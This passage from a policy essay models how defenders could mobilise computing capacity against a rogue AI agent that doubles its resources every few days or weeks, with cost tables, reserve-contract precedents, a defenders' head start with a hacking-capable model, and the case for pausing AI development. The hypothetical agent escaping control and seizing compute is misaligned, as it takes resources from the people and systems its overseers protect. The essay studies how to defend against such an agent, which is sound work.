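with *T* in weeks. The table applies this to the worked example, with 40 million H100-equivalents running worldwide and 1 percent of them, or 400,000, ready for defence. It assumes a rent of $2 an hour for each.

| Agent's doubling time | Extra standing capacity equal to one week saved | Extra H100-equivalents | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 127 times the present amount | more than exist | not possible |
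| 1 week | 100% | 400,000 | $7.0 billion |
| 2 weeks | 41% | 166,000 | $2.9 billion |
| 4 weeks | 19% | 76,000 | $1.3 billion |

Making up for a delay of *k* weeks means multiplying the standing capacity by 2^(*k*/*T*), where *T* is the agent's doubling time in weeks, so the capacity needed rises steeply with the delay. To offset a four-week delay against an agent that doubles weekly, the defender would need 16 times the standing capacity, or 16 percent of all the AI compute in the world. Cutting four weeks of delay would almost certainly be cheaper. Against an agent that doubles every four weeks, doubling the standing capacity would be enough, but that agent needs 53 weeks to match the defence and would lose even if the defence lagged by 26 weeks. Buying extra standing capacity matters most for doubling times near two weeks, where a few weeks decide the outcome.

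These figures understate the value of standing capacity in one respect, since defenders who are ready on the first day can also remove some of the agent's resources and slow its growth. But idle chips are useless without trusted software and people to direct them, and the price includes neither.

Customers could also use the reserved chips until the government needed them. Amazon sells spare cloud capacity at a discount on condition that it can take the machines back with two minutes' notice, and a government could pay for a similar right. If customers accepted interruption in return for 50 cents off each chip-hour, a reserve of 400,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.8 billion a year instead of $7.0 billion. This arrangement would suit research and image generation much better than hospital records.

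### Reserve contracts for aircraft and factories

The United States has used contracts like this for aircraft since the early 1950s. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet promise planes and crews for emergencies, and in return they can compete for the government's peacetime transport business. The government does not have to own the planes between emergencies. In August 2021 the Pentagon called on 18 airliners to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan.

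A proposed Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network would extend the idea to factories. Companies would normally make civilian goods and switch to military ones in an emergency, with the contracts and technical preparation already in place. Like the educational orders of the 1930s, the network would get part of the conversion done before the crisis.

Airliners are an easy case because they already carry passengers. A factory has to change its product, and one that can make several things is usually less efficient than one built for a single product. The government would have to pay for that inefficiency and for regular practice. Without practice, it might discover only in the emergency that the machines don't work, as the US Army did with shell bodies in Mesquite.

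Defensive computing is probably closer to the airliners, as long as the reserve includes tested software. A contract that covered only the chips would provide plenty of computers but too few prepared jobs, as happened with Folding@home.

### Vaccines in 100 days

The most ambitious attempt to shorten a conversion time is the 100 Days Mission, which Britain launched with the other G7 countries in 2021. It aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The United States gave its first public coronavirus vaccinations 338 days after the virus's genome was published.

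Design took only two of those days, so the mission has to save time elsewhere. Scientists develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, then adapt the closest one to the new virus. Health agencies agree on trial plans beforehand, and factories stay ready to make the vaccine.

Uganda's response to an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, is one example of this. Uganda declared the outbreak on 30 January 2025 and began a vaccine trial four days later, using experimental doses that were already in the country. The outbreak was too small to show how well the vaccine worked.

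Treatments have lagged behind vaccines, according to the mission's progress reports. Preparation also costs money every year, whether or not a pandemic comes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which leads the vaccine work, put the cost of its plan for 2022 to 2026 at $3.5 billion. Much of this will go to vaccines that nobody ever needs, but the total is small compared with the possible benefit. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days could have prevented about 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, though they assumed that the vaccine would work and that factories could make enough of it.

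Cutting the lag in the worked example from 26 weeks to 100 days would lower the critical doubling time from about two weeks to about seven and a half days. But the mission's 100 days start only when somebody recognises the threat, and an epidemic that spread as fast as the early coronavirus would still need distancing to hold it back until the vaccine was ready.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. The selected organisations therefore had about two months to find and fix flaws before similar ability became widely available.

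It is hard to say how much they gained. Epoch AI judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but found it unclear how much it helped in practice with discovering them. Defenders need to discover flaws before they can fix them, though knowing which ones an attacker could use also helps.

One drawback was that those outside the programme, such as a small hospital or a volunteer software project, had to wait for protection, and Anthropic chose who got it early. Opening the programme to everyone would have ended the defenders' head start, because attackers would have joined too.

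Finding flaws faster also means installing more repairs in a hurry. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, among others. The Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to repair flaws that AI had found, and that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such repairs. The government and the companies said there was no evidence linking the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Hurried repairs therefore explain at least one of these failures, but perhaps not many more.

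In an older case, from July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Companies can limit this risk by installing each repair on a few machines first and waiting a day. An agent that doubles weekly grows by about 10 percent in that day, which is worth accepting to avoid a mistake that could disable much of the defence. If the agent doubles daily, installing the repair everywhere at once may be the better choice, despite the risk.

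Many useful repairs can be made without an advanced model and without much hurry. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 attack in which an unskilled hacker used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. Zurier reports that CISA likewise found that new AI attack tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, only faster and on more targets. Fixing such weaknesses limits what a rogue agent could take, and the protection is already in place when the threat begins.

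### Slowing AI development to gain time

Most of these measures take months or years to set up, and slower AI development would give defenders more of that time. OpenAI tried this on a small scale after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training on models meant for release, and that many research jobs stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI says the security work caused significant costs and delays for its research.

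Such a pause helps most if defenders use it to prepare. If six months of slower progress let them cut the mobilization lag from 26 weeks to 13, an agent would have to double every week instead of every two weeks to match the mobilized defence in time. If they prepared nothing, the same danger would arrive six months later. A pause in research also frees chips and experts for defence, so OpenAI's pause was partly a mobilization.

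A company that slows down alone loses some of its lead. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed ones in early December. If every leading closed developer stopped for three months while open-weight developers kept their pace, the open models would catch up, and anyone can run open models without monitoring. An agreement among all the main developers would avoid this, but they would need a way to check on one another, and whoever enforced the agreement would gain a lot of power over the industry.

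Slower AI progress would also hold back the tools that defenders use. Drexler's prepared world depends on plenty of powerful AI, and GAO notes that generative AI already helps defenders find flaws in code and search network records. This objection to slowing down is weaker while defenders leave known flaws unpatched, since better models would not make anyone install the patches.

The growing supply of chips is a harder problem for a pause. At its recent rate, the world's AI compute would grow by about 60 percent in six months, unless the pause also covered chip production. Developers could then use the extra chips to catch up quickly, and defenders would face a sudden jump in AI ability instead of a steady rise.

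A company that ties a pause to particular preparations, as OpenAI tied its paused research to a security standard, avoids stopping for longer than the work requires. But if the company judges for itself whether it has met the standard, it has a strong commercial reason to decide that it has. Outside auditors could make that judgement more credible, though they would need enough access and expertise to disagree with the company.
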